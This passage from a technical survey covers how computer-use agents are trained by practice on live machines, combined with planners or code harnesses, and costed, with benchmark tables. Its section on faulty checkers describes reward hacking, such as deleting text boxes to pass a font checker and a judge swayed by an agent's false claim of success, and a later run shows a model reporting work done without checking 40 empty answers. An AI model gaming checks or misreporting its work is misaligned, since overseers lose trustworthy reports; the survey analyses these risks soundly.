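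Some of the training data came from other companies' models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning, and OpenCUA-72B also learned from 8,000 Ubuntu trajectories that OpenAI's o3 produced with the grounding model Jedi. Claude's reasoning may have given Qwen new knowledge about planning, or it may have prompted Qwen to use knowledge it already had. The published experiments don't separate the two effects.

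Repeated attempts could help show whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. Given 16 tries per task and 50 steps per try, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B solved 39.2% of OSWorld tasks at least once, compared with 18.4% on a single try. A builder could test the base model the same way, in the same harness, with a few worked examples of the action format in its prompt. If the base model solved a task even once, the task would be within its existing ability, and training would mainly have made the model more dependable at it. The evidence for a new ability would be much stronger if the base model failed all 16 times at a task the trained agent usually completes.

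## Improve the agent by practice on live computers

An agent trained only to copy human recordings improves less and less as more recordings are added, as happened with OpenCUA. The recordings also contain few of the situations that an agent creates through its own mistakes. Practice on live computers addresses both problems because the agent produces its own data and sees the results of its mistakes.

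Even with practice, gains level off if developers train the model only on its successful attempts. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *EvoCUA* when they had OpenCUA-72B attempt generated tasks and fine-tuned it on the successful attempts, a method called rejection sampling. The gain was 2.6 points with 20,000 samples, 6.8 with 226,000 and 8.1 with a million, so the last 1.3 points took over four times as much data. Successful attempts mostly repeat what the model can already do. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, which contain information about what the model can't do.

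### The practice loop

Suppose the task is to change all the text in a presentation to one font. Software copies the file to several identical virtual machines and opens it, and the agent makes one attempt on each. After each attempt, a checking program reads the fonts in the saved file. If $s_T$ is the final state of the machine and $V$ is the checker, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(s_T) \text{ is true} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

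Training then updates the model using these rewards. Many teams use GRPO, which is based on a group-relative advantage, and apply it to whole attempts instead of single clicks. The updated model attempts the next tasks.

### Writing tasks with their checkers

Unlike a mathematics problem, a desktop task such as formatting a presentation doesn't come with an answer to check against, so each task needs its own checker. Writing these checkers used to take expert work. *CUA-Gym* (2026) assigns it to coding agents, which write each task's instruction, starting state and reward function as one verified set. It also provides a shared pool of synthetic web applications, so new tasks don't each require new software.

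For EvoCUA, a vision-language model receives a user's role, a skill and some files, then writes a task instruction and a checker for it together. Some files are generated documents with varying names, prices and dates. Others are real slides, images and audio from the internet, which are messier. The system runs the checker immediately and sends any error messages back to the model to fix. A reference agent then attempts the task. Where the checker and a separate reward model give very different pass rates, people inspect a sample. This process produced tens of thousands of tasks.

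*SCALECUA*, a July 2026 project from Tsinghua University and Z.AI, divides task creation among three language-model agents. The first proposes a task and its checker, the second reviews them for ambiguities and faulty logic, and the third tries the task on a live machine. The team generated over 24,000 tasks this way and kept nearly 3,000 for reinforcement learning. When they removed the reviewing agent, the share of checkers that could run fell from 94.5% to 62.3%.

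The software also creates new tasks from the agent's own attempts. After a failure, it finds the step where the agent first went wrong and splits the task into easier ones, each with its own starting state and checker. After successes, it chains similar tasks into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the agent's score on OSWorld from 64.6% to 68.7%.

Generated training tasks can accidentally duplicate test tasks. Xue and colleagues removed tasks that matched OSWorld's instructions, starting states or checkers. The SCALECUA team found two near-copies of test instructions and 22 reused checkers among 1,049 OSWorld-style training tasks.

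### Running many slow machines

A live desktop takes time to open windows and load pages, and *ARPO* (2025) identifies these delays as a major obstacle to collecting attempts. The usual solution is to run many machines at once. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. EvoCUA's platform can sustain over 100,000, but SCALECUA scored higher with 600, so a builder doesn't need the largest installation.

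A few very long attempts can delay training, so UI-TARS-2 starts each update once enough attempts have finished and leaves the others running. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves the machine's state partway through a task, so the agent can practise a later part without repeating the beginning.

The machines also have to behave correctly. Xue and colleagues repaired a keyboard mapping that confused "<" with ">" and installed fonts so that documents kept their normal layout. Without such repairs, an agent can lose its reward after pressing the right key. Even when the researchers removed randomness from the model's choices, success rates varied because of system delays.

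### Choosing tasks of useful difficulty

As with single clicks, a group of attempts at a task is useful only if the results are mixed. If the agent completes a task with probability $p$ and makes eight independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% for $p = 0.5$, 57% for $p = 0.1$ and only 15% for $p = 0.02$. Practice on very hard tasks therefore wastes most of the machine time.

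ARPO's developers kept only tasks that baseline agents could sometimes complete. EvoCUA's software adjusts the number of attempts to the agent's success rate on each task, so that more go to tasks with inconsistent results. The SCALECUA team keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of the success rate for each task. After each group of attempts, the new estimate is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest rate, so eight successes out of eight would move it from 0.5 to 0.6. The weight for selecting a task is

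$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat p - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

A task with a 50% success rate gets a weight of 1, and one at 10% or 90% gets 0.28. A fifth of each batch comes from outside the preferred tasks, so the agent still practices the others. Without this selection method, the final score was 63.7% instead of 68.7%. According to *SCALECUA*, DART-GUI and GUI-Owl-1.5 also combine efficient sampling with large-scale reinforcement learning.

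### One reward for dozens of steps

A 40-step attempt receives a single reward of 0 or 1. If it fails only because step 12 was wrong, simple group-relative training still makes all 40 steps less likely. Good steps also occur in successful attempts, so these errors partly cancel out, but only over many attempts.

UI-TARS-2 uses an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a second network, called a value model, that predicts the final reward from each point in an attempt. A step that improves the prediction can get credit even if the agent fails later. PPO gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO in the team's comparison. At first, the value model's predictions often ran opposite to the actual rewards, so the team had to train it separately before using it.

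Xue and colleagues instead compare a failed attempt with a successful one and look for the first step where the agent took different actions from equivalent machine states. They use the two actions as a preference pair for DPO. A second pair covers the next step. In the preferred response, the agent notices the unexpected screen and plans a recovery, while in the rejected one it continues without adjusting. This automates much of the correction work that annotators did by hand for UI-TARS.

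EvoCUA also reports a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment that divides an attempt's advantage $A$ equally among its $T$ steps, so each step gets $A/T$. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73. Each step then gets +0.173 in a 10-step success and +0.043 in a 40-step one, so steps in shorter solutions are reinforced more strongly. This method clearly outperformed GRPO trained on only the final part of each attempt, but it needs many more updates. EvoCUA's published gains come from rejection sampling and DPO.

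An agent's input includes only its latest screenshots, so training on a whole attempt as a single sequence would not match the input the model had at each step. Training on every step separately avoids this mismatch but turns a 50-step attempt into 50 examples. SCALECUA groups steps into overlapping segments, which reduces the 50 examples to about ten and shortens a training round from 750 seconds to 265.

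Keeping at least five recent screenshots also gave the best results. On one task, saving open blog articles as PDFs named after their titles, the agent succeeded in seven of eight attempts with this setting and in none with a setting of one or fifteen. It forgot to rename the files with a setting of one and tended to repeat itself with eight or more. The differences across all of OSWorld were much smaller, with scores of 58.9% for five, 56.4% for one and 56.8% for fifteen.

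### Faulty checkers and shortcuts

A checker that runs can still give the wrong verdict. Experts reviewed 100 attempts at SCALECUA's OSWorld-style tasks and agreed with the checkers on 78. The experts judged that 82 attempts had succeeded and 18 had failed, but the checkers rejected 13 of the successes and accepted nine of the failures. In this small sample, successes therefore received an average reward of 0.84 and failures 0.5. Training would still favour success, but the difference in reward is only 0.34, compared with 1 for a perfect checker.

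Random checker errors mainly slow learning. A checker that accepts the same shortcut every time is worse, because the agent can learn the shortcut (reward hacking). The SCALECUA team published a checker with some details masked. It collects a property, such as the font, from every element with content, and gives full marks if it finds only the requested value. An agent could delete all but one text box, change its font and earn the full reward. The team doesn't report that any agent did this, but a builder could prevent it by also checking that the text is unchanged.

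For the many web tasks that have no definite final state a program can check, the UI-TARS-2 team trained the model itself as a judge, which reads the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, the judge had an F1 score, which penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected attempts, of 83.8. It still accepted a relatively large share of failures. The team argues that this did little harm because failed attempts also contain many correct steps, and a manual inspection found no substantial signs of reward hacking. But a judge built from the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes the agent does, and because it reads the agent's text, it may accept a failed attempt that the agent convincingly describes as a success.

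Xue and colleagues found that training on too many examples of successful endings made the model stop early, while too few left it unable to stop. For impossible tasks, they train only on the reasoning and the declaration of failure, leaving out all the actions in between. This could teach an agent to give up without investigating properly, so a builder should test the agent on feasible tasks that look impossible.

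### What practice added

These are the OSWorld scores before and after practice. UI-TARS-2's starting score is from after supervised fine-tuning, and the others are for the released base models.

| Agent | Base model | Before → after, % | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | Seed-1.6 | 43.0 → 47.5 | Closed |
| AutoGLM-OS | GLM-4-9B-0414 and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | – → 48.0 | Unconfirmed |
| DART-GUI-7B | – | – → 42.1 | Unconfirmed |
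| GUI-Owl-1.5 | – | – → 56.5 | Unconfirmed |
| EvoCUA-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 30.6 → 46.1 | Public |
| EvoCUA-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 41.0 → 56.7 | Public |
| SCALECUA-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 33.9 → 67.7 | Public |
| SCALECUA-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8 → 68.7 | Public |

The scores for AutoGLM-OS, DART-GUI and GUI-Owl-1.5 (listed there as Mobile-Agent-v3.5) come from a comparison in *SCALECUA*, which gives no starting scores for them and so doesn't show how much they gained. *SCALECUA* labels all three "open-source", but also uses that label for UI-TARS-2, which Xue and colleagues list as closed. A builder should therefore confirm that the weights are available before relying on any of the three, and check whether CUA-Gym's release includes trained weights as well as tasks.

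Practice added 8.2 of the 15.7 points that EvoCUA's 32-billion-parameter model gained, through rejection sampling, DPO and a second round of both. A better set of actions, including triple clicks and holding down Shift, added 4.8 points, and fine-tuning on about 1,000 starting examples added 2.6. On OpenCUA-72B, which already had a suitable set of actions, the starting examples and practice together added 10.7 points.

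EvoCUA's results also suggest that training mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes complete, rather than giving it new abilities. The 32B model led its base by 15.7 points with one attempt per task, but by only 4.9 points with 16. The evidence is uncertain because Xue and colleagues describe 4.9 points as the largest lead in this experiment, which conflicts with the 15.7-point lead unless the two measurements used different settings.

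SCALECUA started from the same 8B model as EvoCUA-8B and scored 21.6 points higher with the same 50-step budget. It used full online reinforcement learning, but its tasks and harness also differed. Its experiments on the 9B model suggest that the supply of tasks mattered most. Without segmented training, the model still reached 62.2%, well above the 43.9% reported for the base model in that experiment. Measured from that base score, the total gain is 24.8 points instead of 26.9. The final score is fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points over four runs.

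AutoGLM-OS, the agent in *ComputerRL* (2025), combines direct calls to programs with clicks and typing. It needs at most a third as many steps as the strongest competing methods. Its score therefore reflects its different interface as well as its practice on live computers.

Practice on one set of programs can help an agent use others, but a builder can't assume it will. UI-TARS-2 practised mostly in browsers, including on tasks from 690 websites. Besides its gain on OSWorld, it improved from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld and from 83.7% to 88.2% on a web test. If each score comes from one run, any one of these gains could be luck, but it's unlikely that all three are. *ARPO* reports large gains on tasks like those used in training and hardly any on others.

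Practice can also weaken other skills. EvoCUA-32B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 57.1% to 49.8%, and its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. Xue and colleagues blame the general training data, which lacked the kind of written reasoning that the base model was trained on. The version built on OpenCUA-72B did not decline overall.

### Holo3 and its generated companies

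H Company's *Holo3* (2026) announced two agents on 31 March, with higher scores than any in the table. Holo3-35B-A3B completed 77.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks and Holo3-122B-A10B completed 78.85%. The smaller agent, built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has public weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. H Company lists a non-commercial, research-only licence for the larger one.

H Company's model card, *Holo3 35B A3B*, lists supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as the model's training stages. The training data includes examples of navigation from human and generated instructions, with variations to prepare the model for unexpected situations. It also includes open-source datasets and samples annotated by people.

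H Company ran some of the practice in what it calls its Synthetic Environment Factory. Coding agents receive a description of a business scenario, program the websites from scratch, and write tasks with verification scripts. The company's *Open beta* reports thousands of these environments. In one difficult business task, the agent has to read equipment prices from a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget, and email everyone an approval or rejection. The company tested Holo3 on 486 business tasks of its own, so those results depend partly on which tasks it chose.

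The aggregator gentic.news lists an OSWorld-Verified score of 80.4% for the 35B agent, 2.6 points above H Company's result. It also marks the agent as not open source, although the weights are public, so the score should be checked against the OSWorld team's own records. If each score comes from a single run, the difference could be due to chance alone.

The launch post doesn't give the number of training tasks, an ablation of the training stages or an error rate for the verification scripts. It doesn't release the environments or the training data either. Outsiders can download the 35B agent and repeat the test, but they can't repeat the training from the post or find out which part mattered.

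H Company has also trained an agent from a different base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The company reports that the score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 49.8% to 76.7%, a 54% reduction in failures. Its methods therefore seem to work on more than one family of models, but the company's *Holotron 3 Nano* describes the data as proprietary, so this result is no easier to reproduce.

Holo3.1 followed in June 2026 and extended the training to phones. According to *Holo3.1*, the 35B agent's AndroidWorld score rose from 67% to 79.3%. The 0.8B, 4B, 9B and 35B versions have public weights. H Company has since released Holo4 in two sizes, 27B and 35B-A3B, and lists both as open weights. Holo4 can write and run code and call other programs as well as use the screen, so measuring how much its training improved its use of the screen would require a test with those tools switched off.

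## Add a stronger planner or a code interface without retraining

A builder can also improve an agent without changing any weights, by having a stronger model do the planning or by letting the agent use code as well as the mouse. Both methods have produced large gains, but much of the gain often comes from a closed model or command-line access, so it can be weak evidence of the released model's own ability.

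### One click in a composite agent

Suppose a user asks a composite agent to export the overdue invoices as a PDF, and the accounting program already shows the right list. One click then involves these operations:

1. The harness sends the planner the instruction, a record of the earlier steps and the current screenshot.
2. The planner writes the next step in words, such as "click the Export button above the invoice table".
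3. The harness sends this sentence and the screenshot to the grounding model, which returns a point.
4. The harness converts the point to display pixels if necessary and clicks there.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the planner, with the last step added to the record.

For a keyboard shortcut or typed text, the harness skips the grounding model because the action needs no position.

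The grounding model receives only the planner's sentence and the screenshot, so if the screen has two Export buttons, the sentence must distinguish them. After a missed click, the planner receives an unchanged screenshot and must infer whether it chose the wrong button or the click landed beside the right one. If the inference is wrong, the planner may abandon a good plan.

### What each part added to o3

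OpenAI's o3 is a general reasoning model. Yutori's leaderboard lists it both alone and with open grounding models, which makes it a useful test case. These are its scores on OSWorld-Verified, with GPT-5 for comparison:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Code actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 | No |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 | No |
| o3 with GTA1-7B | – | 48.6 | 53.1 | Yes |
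| GPT-5 with GTA1-32B | – | – | 63.4 | Yes |

Adding Jedi-7B raised o3's score by 28 points at 100 steps. With 15 steps, the pair scored nearly twice as high as o3 alone with 100, probably because an agent that clicks accurately wastes fewer steps retrying. Some of the gain may come from differences in prompts and harness.

The planner also matters, since Jedi-7B reached only 27.0% on the original OSWorld with the older GPT-4o.

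In the results listed by Savarese and colleagues, a version of o3 that OpenAI adapted for computer use completed 42.9% of the original OSWorld tasks in 200 steps, while ordinary o3 with GTA1-7B completed 45.2% in 100. Pairing o3 with an open 7-billion-parameter model therefore worked about as well on these tasks as OpenAI's own adaptation.

The 2.1-point difference between Jedi-7B and GTA1-7B at 100 steps is harder to interpret. GTA1 uses a different grounding model, but it also samples several proposals for each step and takes its set of actions from Agent S2. The OSWorld team also marks the GTA1 runs as using code actions and the Jedi runs as not. Any of these changes could explain the difference, and so could chance, because the standard deviation of a difference between two such runs is up to 3.7 points. GTA1-7B is clearly better at locating targets on still screenshots (50.1% against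 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro), but these live scores don't show that it works better with o3.

Savarese and colleagues sample several proposals at each step because an agent on a live computer often can't undo an action, so it must compare options before acting. A judge, which can be the planner itself, picks one proposal, and the grounding model then locates the target. With o3 on the original OSWorld, sampling eight proposals instead of one raised the score from 41.3% to 43.4% at 50 steps and from 43.4% to 45.2% at 100. These gains are small enough to be chance. The method appears to help a weaker agent more. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did better with 32 proposals per step and 15 steps than with one proposal per step and 100 steps. The planner can generate the proposals in parallel, which saves time but uses more computing power.

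Savarese and colleagues also varied the planner and the size of the grounding model separately:

| OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 53.1 | 61.0 |
| GTA1-32B | 55.4 | 63.4 |

Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about eight points, while using a grounding model more than four times as large added just over two. A builder who already has a decent grounding model should therefore spend money on the planner first. But the benefit of a better planner may not carry over to other systems. On WindowsAgentArena, a test on live Windows machines, GPT-5 scored 1.3 points higher than o3 with the smaller grounding model and 0.6 points lower with the larger one.

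### Agent S and the best of ten attempts

Agent S is a series of open frameworks from the company Simular that combine a planner with memory and visual grounding. According to Yutori's list, Agent S2 completed 45.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in 50 steps with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as its planner. The next version, S2.5, reached 56.0% in 100 steps with o3 and no code actions.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) introduced Agent S3, which can also write code. Agent S3 scored 61.1% with o3 and averaged 62.6% over ten runs with GPT-5. The paper reports a gain of 13.8 points over Agent S2, with 52% fewer model calls and 62% less time per task. The gain looks smaller against the more recent S2.5, which Savarese and colleagues list at 58.4% with GPT-5.

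The paper's main contribution is a judge that chooses among complete attempts. The agent tries the same task ten times from the same starting state, and the judge selects one result. This raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5 and from 49.8% to 60.2% with the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Another judging method, WebJudge, reached only 50.4% with GPT-5 Mini and the same number of attempts, which suggests that extra attempts help little without a judge that can recognise a good one.

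A mixture of attempts by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.6%, which the paper describes as surpassing the human score of 72.36%. The difference is less than one of the 369 tasks. The agent also had ten attempts per task, and the human score comes from the original OSWorld.

Making ten attempts and keeping the best works well if the task produces a file, because the user can discard the other nine. It fails if the task is to send an email or place an order, because the recipient gets all ten. A score from a single attempt is a better guide to unattended work on real accounts.

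### Composites without a closed planner

A released model's score when it works alone can be a poor guide to how useful its family is in a larger agent. Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed only 5.0% of OSWorld-Verified alone, yet Jedi-7B, which started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is one of the two models in an agent that completes 51%.

But most of that agent's decisions come from o3, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. OpenAI can monitor the requests, and it can take away the composite's planner by retiring the model, changing it or blocking a customer. None of this applies to downloaded weights, so a composite made only of open models is better evidence of what a release makes permanently possible.

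Yutori's list includes few composites without a closed planner. The clearest candidate is Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-32B, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, whose entry lists no closed planner. It completed 38.9% of tasks with a 50-step limit, while o3 with Jedi-7B completed 50.6% with the same limit. Neither used code actions. The 11.7-point gap is too large to be chance, but it is only a rough estimate of the effect of giving up a closed planner, because the two harnesses also differ.

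By 2026, a builder restricted to open weights could do better with an end-to-end agent. GUI-Owl-1.5 32B completed 55.4% of tasks in 50 steps by itself. The open-weight Holo3-35B-A3B averaged 80.4% over two 100-step runs, according to gentic.news. It beat every 2025 composite on the list, including those that chose the best of ten attempts. In August 2026, it was still behind Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework with code actions that scored 90.2%.

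### Code in addition to the mouse

Changing the status of 29 customers with the mouse takes dozens of clicks, any of which can miss, while a program can make all the changes in a loop. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes an agent that uses both methods. An Orchestrator divides the task into parts and gives each part either to a Programmer, which writes code, runs it and reads the result, or to a GUI Operator, which uses the mouse and keyboard.

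CoAct-1, which runs on closed OpenAI models, completed 59.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks within 100 steps. That is 3.9 points more than Agent S2.5 with o3 scored without code, and the difference could be due to chance. With a limit of 15 steps, CoAct-1 scored 39.8%, slightly less than o3 with Jedi-7B. So the evidence that code helps on these fairly short tasks is weak. Later work found larger gains on longer tasks, although one widely shared result does not measure what it appears to.

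### The 31B model's jump from 7.6 to 43.2

*StateAct*, from Salesforce AI Research, argues that an agent should work on a program's data wherever it can. If a spreadsheet cell shows 1,240, a screenshot doesn't reveal whether the cell contains that number or a formula, but a line of Python can read the cell directly. The main agent works only through code. It hands visual jobs to a GUI subagent and web pages to another that reads their underlying structure.

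When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker inspects the saved files and application data. It receives the task instruction but not the agent's account of its work, so that account can't mislead it. In one case, it found that only 8 of 14 calendar events had been saved. It is much worse at spotting wrong values, and it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it.

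The Salesforce team tested the system on several benchmarks, including OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 longer desktop tasks. The scores below are partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint reached, whereas a binary score counts only completed tasks. SFR-CUA is Salesforce's internal 31-billion-parameter model.

| Main agent | GUI subagent | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena | AndroidWorld |
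|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | – | 54.8 | 80.9 | 41.6 | 69.0 |
| SFR-CUA alone | – | 7.6 | 66.9 | 40.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in StateAct | Claude | 61.6 | 81.9 | 50.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in StateAct | SFR-CUA | 43.2 | 81.1 | 51.2 | 84.1 |

The score rose from 7.6 with SFR-CUA, a 31B model, working alone to 43.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main agent and SFR-CUA as its assistant. In the second run, Claude did the planning and wrote the code, and SFR-CUA handled only the visual jobs that Claude gave it. A post that accompanies *StateAct* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes the rise as a leap by a small model "punching far above its weight", although the two runs had different main agents.

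The assistant even seems to have hurt performance on these tasks. Claude scored 54.8 alone and 61.6 with its own GUI subagent. With only a command line and no checker or subagents, it still scored 45.9.

Claude alone already scored 80.9 on OSWorld-Verified, so SFR-CUA's rise from 66.9 to 81.1 also doesn't show the effect of moving one model into a better harness. Salesforce's results don't include a run with SFR-CUA as the main agent, which a builder would need to know how much StateAct adds to a model of that size. Outsiders can't do that run because the SFR-CUA weights are not public. The Salesforce team also measured all of these scores itself.

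The fair test of the harness uses Claude in both roles. With the harness, the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 54.8 to 61.6, and the binary score rose from 20.6% to 26.9%, or about seven more completed tasks out of 108, which could be due to chance. Giving the main agent direct control of the mouse and removing the GUI subagent lowered the partial score to 51.3. Removing the checker lowered it only to 57.5, and removing the tools for managing a long task lowered it only to 58.7.

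With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness raised the partial score only from 41.5 to 42.0, although the agent completed three more tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the binary score with Opus 4.8 rose only from 77.3% to 78.4%. This fits the CoAct-1 result, in which code made little clear difference on shorter tasks.

### Eight unchanged models with code

*OpenGCUA*, from Alibaba, provides better evidence that a harness can help without training, because it compares each model with itself. In the baseline, the model uses only the mouse and keyboard but can issue several actions at once. In the full harness, the model at each step writes a Python program that can click, run shell commands, repeat an action, or check a result before continuing.

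In one run, a program clicked a spreadsheet button to generate contracts, read the completion status and checked the output files. It clicked another button to create email drafts only after those checks. With an ordinary batch of actions, the model has to choose both clicks in advance, so the second would happen even if the first had failed.

The model also chooses when to take a new screenshot and keeps a list of unfinished work. If a program's printed output already answers the question, the model can continue without an image.

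The Alibaba team tested eight models on the 82 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that don't need internet access. The average partial score, which includes credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 45.3 to 64.9. The average share of fully completed tasks rose from 19.8% to about 31%. Every model's partial score improved, which would happen only once in 256 times if the harness made no difference.

The team also tested intermediate versions of the harness, which show where the gain came from:

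| Partial score | Mouse and keyboard | With shell commands | With programs | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |

For these three models, shell commands accounted for 19.8 points (72%) of the average gain of 27.4. Combining clicks and commands in programs added 6.1 points, and the remaining features added 1.4. The models that were weakest with the mouse gained most because shell commands gave them another way to do the work. GLM-5.3-Flash rose by 35.2 points and GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the baseline, by 8.7.

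*OpenGCUA* includes no newly trained model. The team has published the harness, prompts and recorded runs, and tested the harness with both open and closed models. By the team's own figures, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 22.0% and 26.8% of the tasks in the full harness, compared with 46.3% for the closed GPT-6 Astra. Using only open models therefore still means a much lower completion rate on long tasks.

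The team then tried a preliminary version of the harness on real Macs, with four tasks and one run per task. GPT-6 Astra completed all four, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max completed three each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash completed two each. That is far too few runs to rank the models, but the recordings show problems that are rare on a test machine. In an earlier run of a shopping task, Qwen3.8-Max tried to inspect an Amazon page but took a screenshot of the whole desktop, where a different shop's login page was in front.

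A single mistake in code can also affect many items at once. In another early run, Qwen3.8-Max had to answer 125 questions in a workbook and wrote a program that covered fixed ranges of rows. The program ran without trouble but left 40 answers empty. It reported that it had processed 85 questions, but the model did not check whether any were missing.

### How much the harness changes a score

A harness can also lower a score. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a text model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, without further training in four harnesses. The everyday tasks, such as reading email and updating support tickets, used software tools instead of a screen. The model passed 32.5% of them in a lightweight harness called ZeroClaw, 26.1% in a simple loop, 12.2% in OpenAI's Codex and 11.4% in OpenClaw. Codex and OpenClaw don't easily accept new tools, so the researchers had to describe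 the test's tools in instruction files, which may explain much of the difference.

OpenForgeRL trains a model inside the harness it will later use, so its gains don't come from the harness alone. Training in ZeroClaw only also raised the model's score in Codex, from 12.2% to 16.8%. Training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together raised it to 32.5%. Some of the skill therefore transfers between harnesses, but most of the gain in Codex required training in Codex.

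Yu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter screen agent from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and announced the release of their models. The agent completed 37.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in 30 steps, compared with 29.4% in 50 steps for Qwen3-VL-8B. But the Qwen team reports 33.9% for the base model, which would cut the gain from 8.3 points to 3.8.

Simple settings, such as the step budget and the number of past screenshots, also matter. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats both as ways to trade compute against accuracy, and varies the budget from 15 to 100 steps and the history from zero to eight screenshots.

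Equal step budgets don't guarantee that two agents had equal opportunities, because a "step" can mean different things. GTA1 may generate eight proposals and judge them in one step, while OpenGCUA may run a program with dozens of clicks. In the OpenGCUA harness, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 102 steps per task to 34, but it wrote about the same amount of text. StateAct's main agent took about 57 turns per task, and its subagents took another 98.

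### Should these results count as screen operation?

The main results differ in what they measure, whose models they use and who did the measuring:

| System | Score | Metric | Weights | Measured or verified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi-7B with o3 | 51.0 | OSWorld-Verified, binary | Grounding model only | OSWorld team |
| GTA1-32B with GPT-5 | 63.4 | OSWorld-Verified, binary | Grounding model only | OSWorld team |
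| Agent S3, best of ten, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 72.6 | OSWorld-Verified, binary | Closed planners | OSWorld team |
| CoAct-1 | 59.9 | OSWorld-Verified, binary | Closed | OSWorld team |
| OpenForge-GUI, 8B | 37.7 | OSWorld-Verified, binary | Release announced | Its developers |
| StateAct with Claude and SFR-CUA | 43.2 | OSWorld 2.0, partial | Closed | Its developers |
| OpenGCUA, eight models | 64.9 | OSWorld 2.0, 82 tasks, partial | Mixed | Its developers |

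The argument for counting code is that users want the work done and rarely care how. OSWorld checks the final state of the machine, so a correctly edited file passes whether the agent used a menu or a script. People who are good with computers also write scripts for repetitive work. Ignoring the most effective method available to an agent would be a mistake when assessing what it could do on an unattended computer.

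The argument against this approach is that the score then measures a different skill. StateAct's main agent called its GUI subagent in only 1.1% of its steps and in 28 of the 108 tasks. A team that compares such a score with a base model's mouse-only score may credit screen training for gains that came from ordinary programming ability. Code also isn't always an option, because much software has no usable API and a company may not let an agent run commands on its machines. A script that edits a file directly can also bypass the program's warnings and checks.

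A builder needs both scores, because the objection is right about what the score measures and the argument for counting code is right about what the agent can do. The base model and the finished agent should both be tested with only the mouse and keyboard to measure how much the conversion added to the model's ability to use a screen. The agent should also be tested with every tool that a particular computer will offer, to measure how much it could accomplish there.

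## Add up the compute, data and labour

Changing the harness requires no training. Training requires processors, recordings and people, and the processor time is the easiest of these to estimate. A model needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Two compute the model's output, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

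$$C \approx 6ND$$

For UI-TARS-72B and the roughly 50 billion training tokens that Qin and colleagues report, this gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times (50 \times 10^9) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{22}$$

NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for training, can perform at most about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ of these operations per second, and training runs achieve only part of that. At 40% of that peak, training UI-TARS-72B would take about 15,000 H100-hours, or ten days on 64 processors, and the 7B version would take about 1,500 H100-hours.

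Spheron, a company that rents out processors, lists the older A100 at $1.48 an hour. An A100 runs at a little under a third of the H100's speed, so the same training would take about 48,000 A100-hours and cost roughly $71,000. Renting a large linked cluster may cost more per processor than renting a single A100.

Training the base model took far more computation than converting it into an agent. The Qwen2-VL report gives 1.4 trillion tokens for training on images and text, 28 times as many as UI-TARS used. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the conversion took about 4% as much computation as that training. Its share of the total is even smaller, because the underlying language model had already been trained on text.

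The estimate for UI-TARS omits failed runs and data production. It also omits the image encoder, which has 675 million parameters and processes four patches for every image token. Including the encoder would add about 4% to the compute per image token in the 72B model and nearly 40% in the 7B model. Qin and colleagues give a single token count for both sizes, so the estimate could instead be too high if the 72B model was trained on only some of the 50 billion tokens.

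### Projects that report their hardware

Microsoft's Fara agents and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoWeb work only in web browsers, and their developers have published hardware figures. The scores below show how a language model judged their performance on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites.

| Agent | Base model | Processors | Training | Processor-hours | Score, % |
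|---|---|---|---|---|---|
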